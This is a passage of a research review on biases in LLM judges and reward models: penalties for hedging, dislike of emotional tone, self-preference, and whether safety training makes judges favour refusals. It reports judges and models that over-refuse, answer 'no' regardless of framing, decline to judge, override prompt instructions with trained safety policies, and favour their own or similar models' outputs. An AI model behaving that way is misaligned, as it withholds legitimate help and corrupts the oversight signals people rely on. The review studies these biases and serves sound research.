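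All five judges became more accurate, by 2 to 17 points, when the hedge was in the *incorrect* answer of a pair, and accuracy barely changed when both answers contained a hedge. The judges therefore consistently mark answers down for hedging, rather than simply being confused by it.

Adding a phrase of certainty to the correct answer of a pair also made judges less likely to choose it, by 2.4 points for GPT-4o and 9.6 for Llama 3 8B. They chose the correct answer most often when it was stated plainly, less often when it was emphatically certain, and least often when it was hedged.

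The penalty for hedging can reverse a ranking of models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, it won 22.8%.

Hedges and phrases of certainty had almost no effect on human raters in the question-answering task. They judged 87.3% of plain answers correctly, 87.3% of answers with phrases of certainty and 87.0% of answers with hedges. The test was small, with 100 answers in each version and nine raters in all, but an effect as large as the one found in Llama 3 8B would have been hard to miss.

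### Reward models and hedges

More recent evidence shows the same leaning in reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The models scored each answer in a plain form ("The answer is ...") and a hedged form ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...").

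It isn't obvious that a reward model should treat these two forms equally, since a reader is better served by a correct answer given directly. Fein and colleagues therefore set out the order they would want from a reward model that is capable of the task:

plain correct ≥ hedged correct ≥ hedged wrong ≥ plain wrong

Under this standard, a hedge may lower a correct answer's score, but never below a wrong answer's, and it should raise a wrong answer's score. The reward models mostly failed to meet both requirements. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6 percentage points on average. The smallest drop was 9.4 points, for an older model that already performed poorly, and the largest was 30.6.

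The model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama 3.1, did no better than the others. On grade-school mathematics, it chose a hedged correct answer over a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it preferred the hedged version of the same wrong answer 2.4% of the time. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI was an exception on one set of general-knowledge questions, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

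The penalty also depends little on whether the reward model answers the question correctly. On the MMLU questions that the Skywork model got wrong, it still scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged one 98.6% of the time.

Earlier work found similar preferences. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average reward scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with phrases of certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones, the same order the five judges showed. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers, and the reward models favoured the version with the higher confidence score whether the answer was good or bad.

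Judges and reward models may have picked up this tendency from people. *Relying on the Unreliable* also examined human preference data and found that annotators were biased against hedges but did not particularly favour phrases of certainty. The nine raters who ignored hedges had a different task. They checked answers against a reference, while preference annotators say which answer they like better, and someone can recognise a hedged answer as correct and still prefer a plain one. A model's penalty for hedges may therefore look like a serious bias when compared with human fact-checking, but fairly ordinary when compared with human preferences.

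### Emotional tone

Pasch cites *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) as showing that judges favour confident wording, but none of the 12 biases in that study concerns confidence or hedging. The closest concerns emotion, which is still relevant here because a warning can be calm or alarmed.

Ye and colleagues took 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions and had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Five of the six judges then gave the same verdict as before in only 65 to 70% of cases, and the sixth, ChatGPT, did so in 80%. When the answers were unchanged, all six repeated their verdict at least 97% of the time.

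Adding emotion to the better answer usually made judges less accurate, while adding it to the worse answer usually made them more accurate, so judges seem to dislike emotional wording. Fear had the largest effect and cheerfulness the smallest. One rewritten answer about which of two numbers is larger begins with "Regrettably". Judges tend to reward regret when they are looking for the safer answer, but they probably penalize it in an answer about arithmetic.

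A judge might therefore prefer a calm warning, or no warning, to an alarmed one. This inference is tentative, because fear is out of place in a mathematics answer but may be appropriate in advice about chest pain.

### One preference or several

GPT-4o was a judge in most of these experiments, and its verdicts don't show a consistent preference for caution. It strongly preferred an apology to no apology, slightly penalised ethical disclaimers, and rejected many correct answers because they contained a hedge. Some of the hedges resembled the apology. One answer began with "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gave one, much as the apologetic answers announced a refusal and then complied.

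However, the experiments differed in the question they put to the judge as well as in the cautious phrases they tested. GPT-4o had to pick the safer answer in the apology experiment, pick the better answer in Pasch's study, and check correctness in the experiments on hedges. It might reward all cautious phrases when the question is about safety and penalise them all when it is about accuracy. In that case the judge would treat cautious phrases as a single category and take it into account only where the instructions make it relevant.

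Results with fake citations suggest that it matters whether judges are asked about safety or general quality. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added fake citations to answers in their safety comparisons, 10 of the 11 judges leaned against the answer with the citation, though some only slightly. Ye and colleagues, whose judges assessed general quality, describe a judge openly favouring answers because they contained citations, even invented ones. The two studies also used different answers and citations, which may explain part of the difference.

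A common factor may also influence how judges treat apologies and hedges. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were judges in both sets of experiments, possibly in different versions. The two GPT-4 models had the strongest preference for the apology and the smallest penalty for hedges in paired answers, while Llama 3 8B had the weakest preference and the largest penalty. This would fit with some judges favoring caution in general. But four judges are very few, and the pattern could equally reflect ability, since *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* found that hedges generally affected more capable judges less.

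Evidence from inside reward models suggests that their penalty for hedging is separate from their other preferences. For each of five reward models, Fein and colleagues took the average difference between its internal activations for hedged and plain answers. This gave a direction that corresponds to hedging, which they removed from the activations before the model computed its score. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer almost disappeared in four of the models and became a small bonus of 3.6 points in the fifth. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which includes questions about safety, stayed at 70.1%.

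If the dislike of hedges and the preference for safe answers depended on the same internal feature, removing it should have damaged the model's safety judgments. The stable average suggests that it didn't, though a gain elsewhere could hide a loss on safety. The benchmark also measures whether the model picks the right answer, not how strongly it favours refusals.

A direct test would add an apology, a disclaimer or a hedge to the same answers and have the same judges choose the safer, the better and the more accurate version. People would rate the same versions for comparison. If the judges' choices depended more on the added wording than on the question they were asked, that would be good evidence for several distinct preferences.

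Until someone runs the test, it is safer to measure refusals and hedges separately, because judges seem more likely to have several preferences than one general preference for caution. A single caution score could come out near zero for a judge that favors refusals and penalizes hedges, because the two preferences would cancel out. A policy trained on that judge's labels could still learn to refuse more often and to express less doubt when it does answer.

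## Whether judges prefer answers that resemble their own

Judges may be lenient toward refusals because refusals resemble what they would have written themselves. If judges favour familiar text, a judge trained to refuse and to warn would favour refusals and warnings, even when another model wrote them. Researchers have looked for this preference in news summaries, chat answers, mathematics, code and medical advice, and found some evidence of it, though less than the early studies suggested. No one appears to have tested directly whether it extends to refusals.

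### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers can't show this, because a judge that writes better answers than its rivals ought to pick them often. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, use people's verdicts as the standard instead. They take pairs in which the judge wrote one of the two answers and compute:

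bias = P(judge picks its own answer, when people prefer that answer) − P(judge picks the other answer, when people prefer that one)

A judge that agrees with people equally often in both situations scores 0. One that always picks its own answer scores 1, and one that never does scores −1.

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's in 300 pairs (the counts here are invented). People prefer the judge's answer in 200 pairs, and the judge agrees in 180 of them (90%). People prefer the other model's answer in the remaining 100, and the judge agrees in 60 of them (60%). The judge's self-preference is the difference, 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

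Wataoka and colleagues applied this measure to eight models of the GPT-4 generation, using votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 had the largest bias, at 0.52. It agreed with people in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94%) when they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of 278 (42%) when they preferred the other answer. Three of the weaker models had a negative bias, meaning they undervalued their own answers.

The figure for GPT-4 is probably too high, because people's votes contain mistakes. Suppose, in another invented case, that a judge's answer is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and that people vote the wrong way a tenth of the time. They would then prefer the judge's answer in 820 pairs and the other answer in 180, but half of those 180 votes would be mistakes. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with 99% of the votes for its own answers and 50% of the votes against them. Its measured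 bias would be 0.49, even though it showed no favouritism. GPT-4 won 88% of the votes in its own pairs, so mistaken votes could have inflated its figure seriously.

One of GPT-4's judgments shows how self-preference might reward caution. Wataoka and colleagues picked it at random from the cases where GPT-4 and the human voter disagreed. The user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer opened with "As a language model AI, I can't see the physical objects around you" and then gave a list. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer went straight to the list, and the voter preferred it. When the two models judged the pair, each preferred its own answer. Training a policy on GPT-4's label would slightly reinforce an unnecessary disclaimer. However, this is only one pair, and the answers also differed in other ways.

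### Can a judge tell which text is its own?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that judges favour their own text because they can identify it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model compared its own summary with one by another model or a person and chose the better one. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked it which of the two it had written.

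All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. This is clear even without human ratings from the pairs that two models both judged. If neither model were biased, their preferences for their own summaries would add up to 1, but the actual sums were higher. The models could also identify their own summaries better than chance, and GPT-4 was the most accurate at 73.5%.

Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to better identify their own summaries. Training on 500 articles raised accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at identifying its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels or comparing lengths, showed the same relationship.

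In another test, the judges saw each summary labeled with the name of its writer, sometimes falsely. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The labels made no clear difference for either model on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

Panickssery and colleagues accept that a correlation can't prove that recognition causes the preference. Greater confidence could also explain the correlation, because both scores are averages of the model's confidence, and the fine-tuning made models more confident in general. If a model already slightly favored the correct answer on authorship and its own text on quality, becoming more confident would raise both scores.

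For the hypothesis about caution, whether a judge recognises its own text would matter less than whether it prefers familiar wording. If a judge favours only text it identifies as its own, that bias has little effect when other models wrote the answers, as they did when GPT-4.1 labeled pairs from 23 open models for Olmo 3. But a judge that prefers familiar wording could still reward a refusal from any of those models if the judge might have refused in similar words.

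### Familiar text and perplexity

The usual measure of how familiar a text is to a model is perplexity. The model reads the text token by token and assigns a probability to each token, given the request and everything before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities in one number:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(token))

A text has low perplexity for a model when the model can predict it well. If the model gives every token in an answer a probability of one half, the answer's perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it because it wrote them by choosing tokens to which it gave high probability. Stock refusals should also have low perplexity for any model that often refuses in those words.

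Wataoka and colleagues sorted the Arena pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. They could do this for only six of their eight judges, because OpenAI's models didn't provide the necessary probabilities. Four of the six favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. When the researchers compared pairs with the same gap in perplexity, whether one of the answers was the judge's own made little difference to those four judges' preferences. They got similar results when they compared newer Llama judges with people, although the data contained no answers by those models.

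This is the best evidence for the idea that judges favour familiar text, the version of self-preference that would carry over to other models' refusals. But the evidence doesn't cover GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias. Nobody changed an answer's perplexity while keeping the rest of it fixed, and familiar answers may also be longer or better formatted, which judges reward for other reasons. One of the four judges, an early OpenAssistant model, doesn't fit the explanation well, because it favoured familiar text more than people did but undervalued its own answers.

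### Deserved and undeserved preference

When a question has a correct answer, a judge's preference can be checked without relying on votes. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, so each preference was either right or wrong.

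The strongest models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. When Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from Alibaba, picked its own answer in these mathematics pairs, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because a strong model is seldom the one that made the mistake. Judges that wrote out long chains of reasoning before the verdict favoured their own wrong answers less often.

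Chen and colleagues interpret the second figure as overconfidence. The same faulty reasoning that led the model to a wrong answer can make that answer look right when the model judges it. Something similar could happen with refusals. A model that wrongly considers a request harmful will refuse it, and may approve of another model's refusal for the same reason. This would link a judge's verdicts to its own refusals without any preference for familiar wording.

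### What the 2026 corrections leave

A judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right. If it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time, which looks like self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The competing answer stays the same. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

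excess = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

They applied this correction to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, with a total of 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. (The paper's introduction and conclusion both report the figure this way, but its abstract uses it for a different quantity.) Half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

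The average hides large differences between judges, as these examples show:

| Judge | Task | Cases | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 58 | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended instructions | 324 | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 20 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mathematics | 73 | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
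| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 59 | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | News summaries (XSUM) | 173 | 50.0% | −19.8 points |

The last two rows are evidence against the recognition account. They cover the judges and articles that Panickssery and colleagues used, and with the correction both judges were *less* likely to pick their own inferior summary than one from another source. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so the result also depends on its judgments. The correction also removed a smaller share of the bias on open-ended instructions (79%) and questions about truthfulness (68%) than on mathematics and code (89%). Preference labels mostly concern open-ended answers, where more of the bias remains.

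The correction does not show that the worry about caution has shrunk by nine-tenths, because it removes anything that the judge's answer and the other model's answer have in common. If a judge favours all stock refusals, whoever wrote them, it would favour its own refusal and the replacement equally, and the excess would be zero. The subtraction is right for testing whether judges favour *themselves*, as Roytburg and colleagues were doing, but not for testing whether they favour text *like* their own. Some of what the correction removes as uncertainty could be a preference for wording that many models share, at least on open-ended tasks.

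In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 judges decide whether an answer met a criterion, one answer and one criterion at a time. For answers that failed the criterion, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

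Programming problems gave the clearest results because automatic tests decide whether the code works. Most judges had ratios above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, which would raise the ratio without any bias. Pombal and colleagues therefore also compared answers of similar difficulty. In that comparison, GPT-5's ratio ranged from 7 to 15 in three of four difficulty bands and was 0 in the easiest.

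They also tested perplexity directly, using the nine judges with open weights. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should fall to 1 when the judge's own answers and other models' answers are equally familiar. For code, it was still 1.48 among the most familiar quarter of answers, so familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference there. Whether the judge attributed the code to itself made more difference. The ratio was 1.88 when the judge correctly identified its own code and 0.72 when it didn't.

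The same test gave a ratio of 1.03 on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by people. The nine judges' ratios there averaged about 1 even without taking perplexity into account, so there was hardly any self-preference to explain. The result therefore doesn't show that familiarity explains self-preference in medical advice, where warnings are common. Among the proprietary judges, GPT-5 favoured its own medical answers, with a ratio of 1.54, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't.

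### Style, authorship and similarity

Other recent experiments suggest that when judges don't know who wrote an answer, much of their preference for their own answers comes from the style of the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list. Each model still had recognisable selection habits. Without labels, self-preference disappeared, and a small preference for other models' sets remained after adjustments for quality and the judges' strictness. When the researchers added labels, judges raised the scores of sets labelled as their own and lowered the scores of sets labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true.

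*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the gap between a judge's rating of its own answer and a "gold" rating meant to reflect the answer's real quality. It identifies the style of the text and the judge's post-training data as two factors that affect this gap.

In a medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. A count of wins would have missed this favouritism in Alibaba's Qwen models, whose answers came first in under 1% of judgments. The Qwen judge still ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did. Judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. Telling judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that recognition drives it. The paper instead describes the effect as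 an affinity for a model's own kind of output.

Judges can also favour similar models from other families. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared judges' scores with a measure of how similar each judged model was to the judge. The correlation averaged 0.84, and a significant relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. If judges generally favour models that answer as they do, they would also favour models that refuse as they do, but the study didn't look at refusals separately.

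### From familiar text to refusals

Models differ a good deal in how they refuse, so the effect of a judge preferring its own style would depend on the judge. In Li and colleagues' comparison of 16 models, 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's refusals gave an ethical reason, while 92% of GPT-4o's gave no reason. If each judge favoured its own style, training on Claude Opus 4.6's labels would push a policy towards giving ethical reasons when it refuses, and training on GPT-4o's labels would push it towards refusing without explanation.

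Refusal styles also change over time. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. GPT-4o's strong preference for answers with an added apology fits the idea that judges favour answers like those they would write. If that is the reason, newer judges from both companies should have a much weaker preference for apologies. Within the Qwen3 family, the 8B model apologised in 14% of its refusals and the 32B model in 61%, so the larger model should have the stronger preference. These predictions are easy to check, but there seem to be no published results.

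Three findings count against a simple link between familiar wording and leniency toward refusals.

In Pasch's data, GPT-4o was more lenient than users toward ethical refusals but not technical ones. A preference for familiar text alone would predict leniency toward both, because many technical refusals should also be familiar to GPT-4o. For example, it would presumably say that it lacked access if someone asked for live data it couldn't get. Other technical refusals would be unfamiliar, since older models said they couldn't answer some requests that GPT-4o would simply answer.

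Nik Khah and Bahreini also found that training can change how a model writes stories without changing its judgments to match. This finding may not apply to refusals, but the proposed explanation for cautious judging depends on a model's writing and judgments changing together.

The most relevant evidence comes from judges asked to classify content as safe or unsafe. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that they tend to apply the policies of the companies that trained them, even when the prompt gives a different policy. They followed the prompt more readily when the researchers disguised the task as sorting texts into "category 1" and "category 2". Renaming the categories shouldn't have helped much if the judges were departing from the prompt's policy because the text was familiar. It seems more likely that they have learned rules about safety and apply them when a task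 appears to be about safety. The same may be true when they compare a refusal with an answer, though this study didn't test that.

A few studies come close to connecting a judge's own refusals with its verdicts. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) had models decide whether responses from their own family were refusals. The small open models SmolLM2 and GLM-4 counted nearly every response to a harmful request as a refusal, including some that ChatGPT-5, the outside reference, counted as compliance. Several judges made the opposite mistake and missed refusals when the responses came from "abliterated" models, which have been edited to stop refusing. So models can misjudge their own family's refusals, but the study measured whether they detected refusals, not whether they preferred them. Mistaking harmful answers for refusals could even work against caution,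 because a judge might then reward a harmful answer when asked to pick the safer response.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) raises the concern that a judge may draw the line between safe and unsafe in the same place as the models it evaluates. Its two judges agreed almost perfectly on which models over-refused (correlation 0.99), but much less on borderline cases of harmful compliance (0.36). They disagreed most about answers with partial disclaimers or a cautious opening. These results again concern how judges classify answers rather than which answers they prefer, and two judges that agree could still share a bias.

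The closest evidence of a link between self-preference and caution comes from the medical criteria in the study by Pombal and colleagues. Judges overrated their own answers more on criteria about emergency referrals and communication than on other criteria. This isn't a preference for cautious advice, because a judge that overrates its own answer on emergency referrals is crediting it with a referral it never made.

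### How to test the link

None of these studies measures whether a judge's own refusal rate or style of refusing predicts how it scores refusals. A judge might favour a refusal because the wording is familiar, or because it would have refused the request too and so rates refusing as the correct response. An experiment would need to separate these explanations. Showing that models which refuse often also score refusals leniently would not be enough, because both explanations predict that correlation.

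The experiment could start from requests that people consider harmless or ambiguous, so that a preference for refusing is hard to justify. For each request, writers who are not judges would prepare one ordinary answer and three refusals of similar length. One refusal would apologise without giving a reason, one would cite the model's rules and one would give a moral reason. People and judges would then compare each refusal with the ordinary answer, in both orders. Each judge would also answer every request many times as if a user had sent it, to show how often it refuses and in what words. For open models, the researchers could also calculate the perplexity of every prepared answer.

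If familiar wording matters, a judge should favour the refusals with the lowest perplexity among refusals of the same request. If the judge's own tendency to refuse matters, its preference for refusals should rise with how often it refuses that request, and the wording should make little difference. Both effects could be present, and a regression with perplexity and refusal rate as separate predictors would estimate how much each contributes. The panel should include models with very different refusal rates, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning, which complied 8% and 38% of the time on the 200 harmful requests that Li and colleagues used.

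*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, offers a way to measure whether judges favour related models. It calculates how much more a judge prefers a related model than the human labels do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. Most of the judges it tested favoured related models. For refusals, though, the comparison with human labels should be kept separate from the comparison with other judges. When all the judges rate the same pairs, the human labels cancel out in the subtraction, leaving only the difference between one judge and the others. The result would therefore be close to zero if every judge on the panel favoured refusals too much by a similar amount.

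Judges may also refuse to judge. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined to rate a quarter of the items in a test of relevance, while another rated them all. The missing verdicts weren't a random sample, and rewording the prompt could change whether a judge answered. In an experiment on refusals, the most cautious judges would probably decline to judge answers to the most sensitive requests, where their bias should be largest. Researchers would have to report how much the result could change if every missing verdict had gone one way or the other.

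Even a clear correlation with perplexity would leave the cause uncertain. To investigate it, researchers could use the fine-tuning method from Panickssery and colleagues to train two copies of one model to refuse the same requests, one with an apology and the other with a moral reason. The copies would differ only in how they refuse. If each favoured refusals in its own wording, familiarity would be the likely cause.

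## Whether safety training causes the preference for caution

GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the two judges that were more lenient than users toward ethical refusals, had both gone through safety training, but their leniency could have other causes. The best available comparison, between judges built from the same pretrained model, suggests that learning to refuse makes a judge favour safer answers. However, those judges' training also differed in other ways, and some caution appears in models that have had no safety training.

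### Four other explanations

A judge asked which answer is less harmful will tend to pick the refusal, whatever its training. To test whether the instructions cause this preference, researchers could keep the judge and the pairs fixed and change only the question. If the preference disappears when the judge is asked for the better or more helpful answer, the instructions caused it. They probably didn't cause Pasch's result, because Pasch used the MT-Bench prompt format, which doesn't mention harm.

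The judge may also favour a refusal because it correctly recognises that the request is harmful. On requests that qualified people consider harmless, an accurate judge would have no reason to favour refusals, but a judge with a learned preference for refusing would still rate refusals too highly. Most of the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested favoured compliance once the user had stated a benign motive, which fits the explanation that they were judging harm accurately.

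Pretraining could also cause the preference for caution. Novels, news reports and forum posts often show decent people refusing to take part in something wrong, so a model could associate refusing with good conduct before any post-training. If a judge model trained only to be helpful also favours refusals more than people do, safety training can't be the whole cause.

Finally, the preference for caution may have started with people. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, and a judge trained on labels like theirs would learn to do the same. Safety training would still have given the judge its caution, but the caution would have come from the labelers. One could test this by training two copies of a model on the same pairs, one with labels from people and the other with labels from a written policy. If only the copy trained on human labels went on to favour refusals, the preference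 came from the labelers, and returning to human labelers would not remove it.

### Judges with and without training to refuse

In *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned several assistants from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a conventional version on public collections of chats and preference pairs, which include many refusals. They trained a helpful-only version on the same collections, altered so that they no longer taught refusing. They then used both versions as judges.

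The test used 196 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. In every pair, the more helpful answer was unsafe and the less helpful one was safe. The prompt told the judge to choose the more helpful answer and defined helpfulness as independent of harm. Its example was accurate instructions for making methamphetamine, which would count as helpful despite being extremely harmful. A judge that followed the prompt perfectly would pick the unsafe answer every time.

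| Judge | Picks the more helpful, unsafe answer | Refuses requests itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, conventional version | 30.1% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpful-only version | 69.9% | 15.1% |
| Conventional version, later tuned to undo its refusals | 52.6% | 21.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier | 54.1% | not measured |
| ShieldLM, a safety classifier | 50.0% | not measured |
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | not measured |

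The conventional version and GPT-4o mostly chose the safer answer, even though the prompt had told them to disregard safety. They scored well below the 50% expected from random choice, so they weren't just bad at recognising helpfulness. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* reports the same failure to follow the prompt in safety classifications.

The last column gives the share of requests that each model refused in four test sets of harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful. Ko and colleagues measured both this refusal rate and how often the model picked the unsafe answer for seven versions of the 8B model. Versions that refused more often tended to pick the unsafe answer less often, with a correlation of −0.93. If the hypothesis is right, a model's own behaviour and its verdicts should be linked in this way. But the safe answers in these pairs need not be refusals, so the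 correlation doesn't show that the judges favoured refusals in particular.

Both versions got the same prompt and came from the same pretrained model, so neither the instructions nor pretraining can explain the difference between them. Neither version seems to have been too weak to judge, since they had similar scores on tests of general ability. The result for the version that the researchers tuned to undo its refusals is harder to interpret. Its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 63% to 23%, so its result of about 50% on the pairs could mean that it was guessing.

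The conventional version also had no safety training of its own. It learned to refuse from ChatGPT's replies in logged conversations and from preference pairs that GPT-4 had rated. So its caution as a judge probably came from OpenAI's safety-tuned models through ordinary training data. Those models may have learned it from people.

The 40-point difference may not measure the effect of safety training, for several reasons. One is that the unsafe answer is the correct choice in all 196 pairs, so a judge that always preferred harmful material would score 100%. The helpful-only version may therefore have its own bias toward harmful answers. Adding pairs in which the safe answer is also the more helpful one would reveal such a bias.

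The two sets of training data also differed in more than safety. The classifier used to find refusals flagged 42% of the turns in the chat data. Pasch found refusals in only about 6% of Chatbot Arena answers, so the classifier probably flagged many ordinary answers too. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't separate refusals for safety from refusals due to ignorance. The effect is visible in a test of short factual questions, where the conventional version left 20% unanswered and the helpful-only version left 2%. Ko and colleagues therefore varied training to decline in general, and safety training is only one part of that.

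Some of GPT-4o's errors may be cases where it declined to choose, rather than votes for the safer answer. The researchers restricted the models they ran themselves to the outputs "A" and "B", but this wouldn't have covered GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

### Pretrained and tuned models on the same dialogues

A comparison of pretrained and instruction-tuned models seems at first to contradict this result. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, took 720 dialogues from Anthropic's public preference data, each with two possible responses. Half the dialogues were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Two people labeled each dialogue, from a group of 33 recruited through a graduate computer science course. The researchers also derived labels from models of up to 8 billion parameters, including pretrained and instruction-tuned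 versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

For most of the comparisons, the researchers inferred each model's preference from the perplexity of the two responses, counting the more predictable one as preferred. They then converted the differences in perplexity to a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. They counted the 20% of pairs with the smallest differences as no preference.

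The pretrained and tuned versions of each model agreed closely, with a weighted kappa above 0.8 (a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones). People agreed with one another much less, at 0.43. Tuning brought the models only marginally closer to the human labels, except for Mistral. If a model's preferences are a matter of which text it predicts well, most of them existed before instruction tuning.

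This is weaker evidence about labelers than it appears, because a labeler chooses between answers in response to an instruction, and tuning could change those choices while barely changing the probabilities the model assigns to text. When Dsouza and Kovatchev prompted the tuned models for ratings and preferences, the results' correlation with human labels was 0.25 at best, lower than for the perplexity-based labels. They didn't prompt the pretrained versions this way, so there is no comparison of stated preferences before and after tuning.

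They also didn't look at refusals separately. If few pairs set a refusal against an attempted answer, two versions of a model could disagree on most of those pairs and still agree on nine pairs in ten overall. In many of the harmlessness dialogues, both responses may be cautious in different ways. In one dialogue that the paper reproduces, the user insists on stealing a car, and both responses point out that this is illegal. One then suggests Uber or Lyft, while the other lectures the user about why laws exist.

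The dialogues and the models are public, so it would be fairly easy to compare the versions on just the pairs in which exactly one response refuses. High agreement on those pairs would be much better evidence against safety training as the cause.

### Fine-tuning and the answer "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) investigated whether fine-tuning makes models favour inaction, though they used moral dilemmas instead of preference labels. They compared language models with people in four studies. The models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, a tendency known as omission bias. Most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question.

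404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model may answer "no" both when you ask whether to leave the call and help and when you ask whether to stay on it. Rewording everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points. It changed the answers of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 by averages of 9.8 to 33.7 points.

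*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the fourth study by Cheung and colleagues, which compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had strong biases toward inaction and toward answering "no". Neither the pretrained version nor Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had these biases, so fine-tuning alone doesn't produce them. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models to be chatbots.

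Including Centaur makes this comparison more useful than comparing only a pretrained model with its chat version. Still, chat tuning teaches a model to follow instructions, adopt a tone and please raters as well as to avoid harm, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Centaur also learned from people's choices, which show little of the bias toward "no", so it may lack the bias because it imitates them. The comparison involves only one model family.

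Later work makes it doubtful that answering "no" is a sign of caution. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas. A model that answers "no" to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" might favor the word "no", the position of "no" in the list of options, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these explanations by changing the order of the options and by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Scores run from −1 to 1, and negative scores mean a bias toward "no", toward the option printed last or toward rejecting the proposal.

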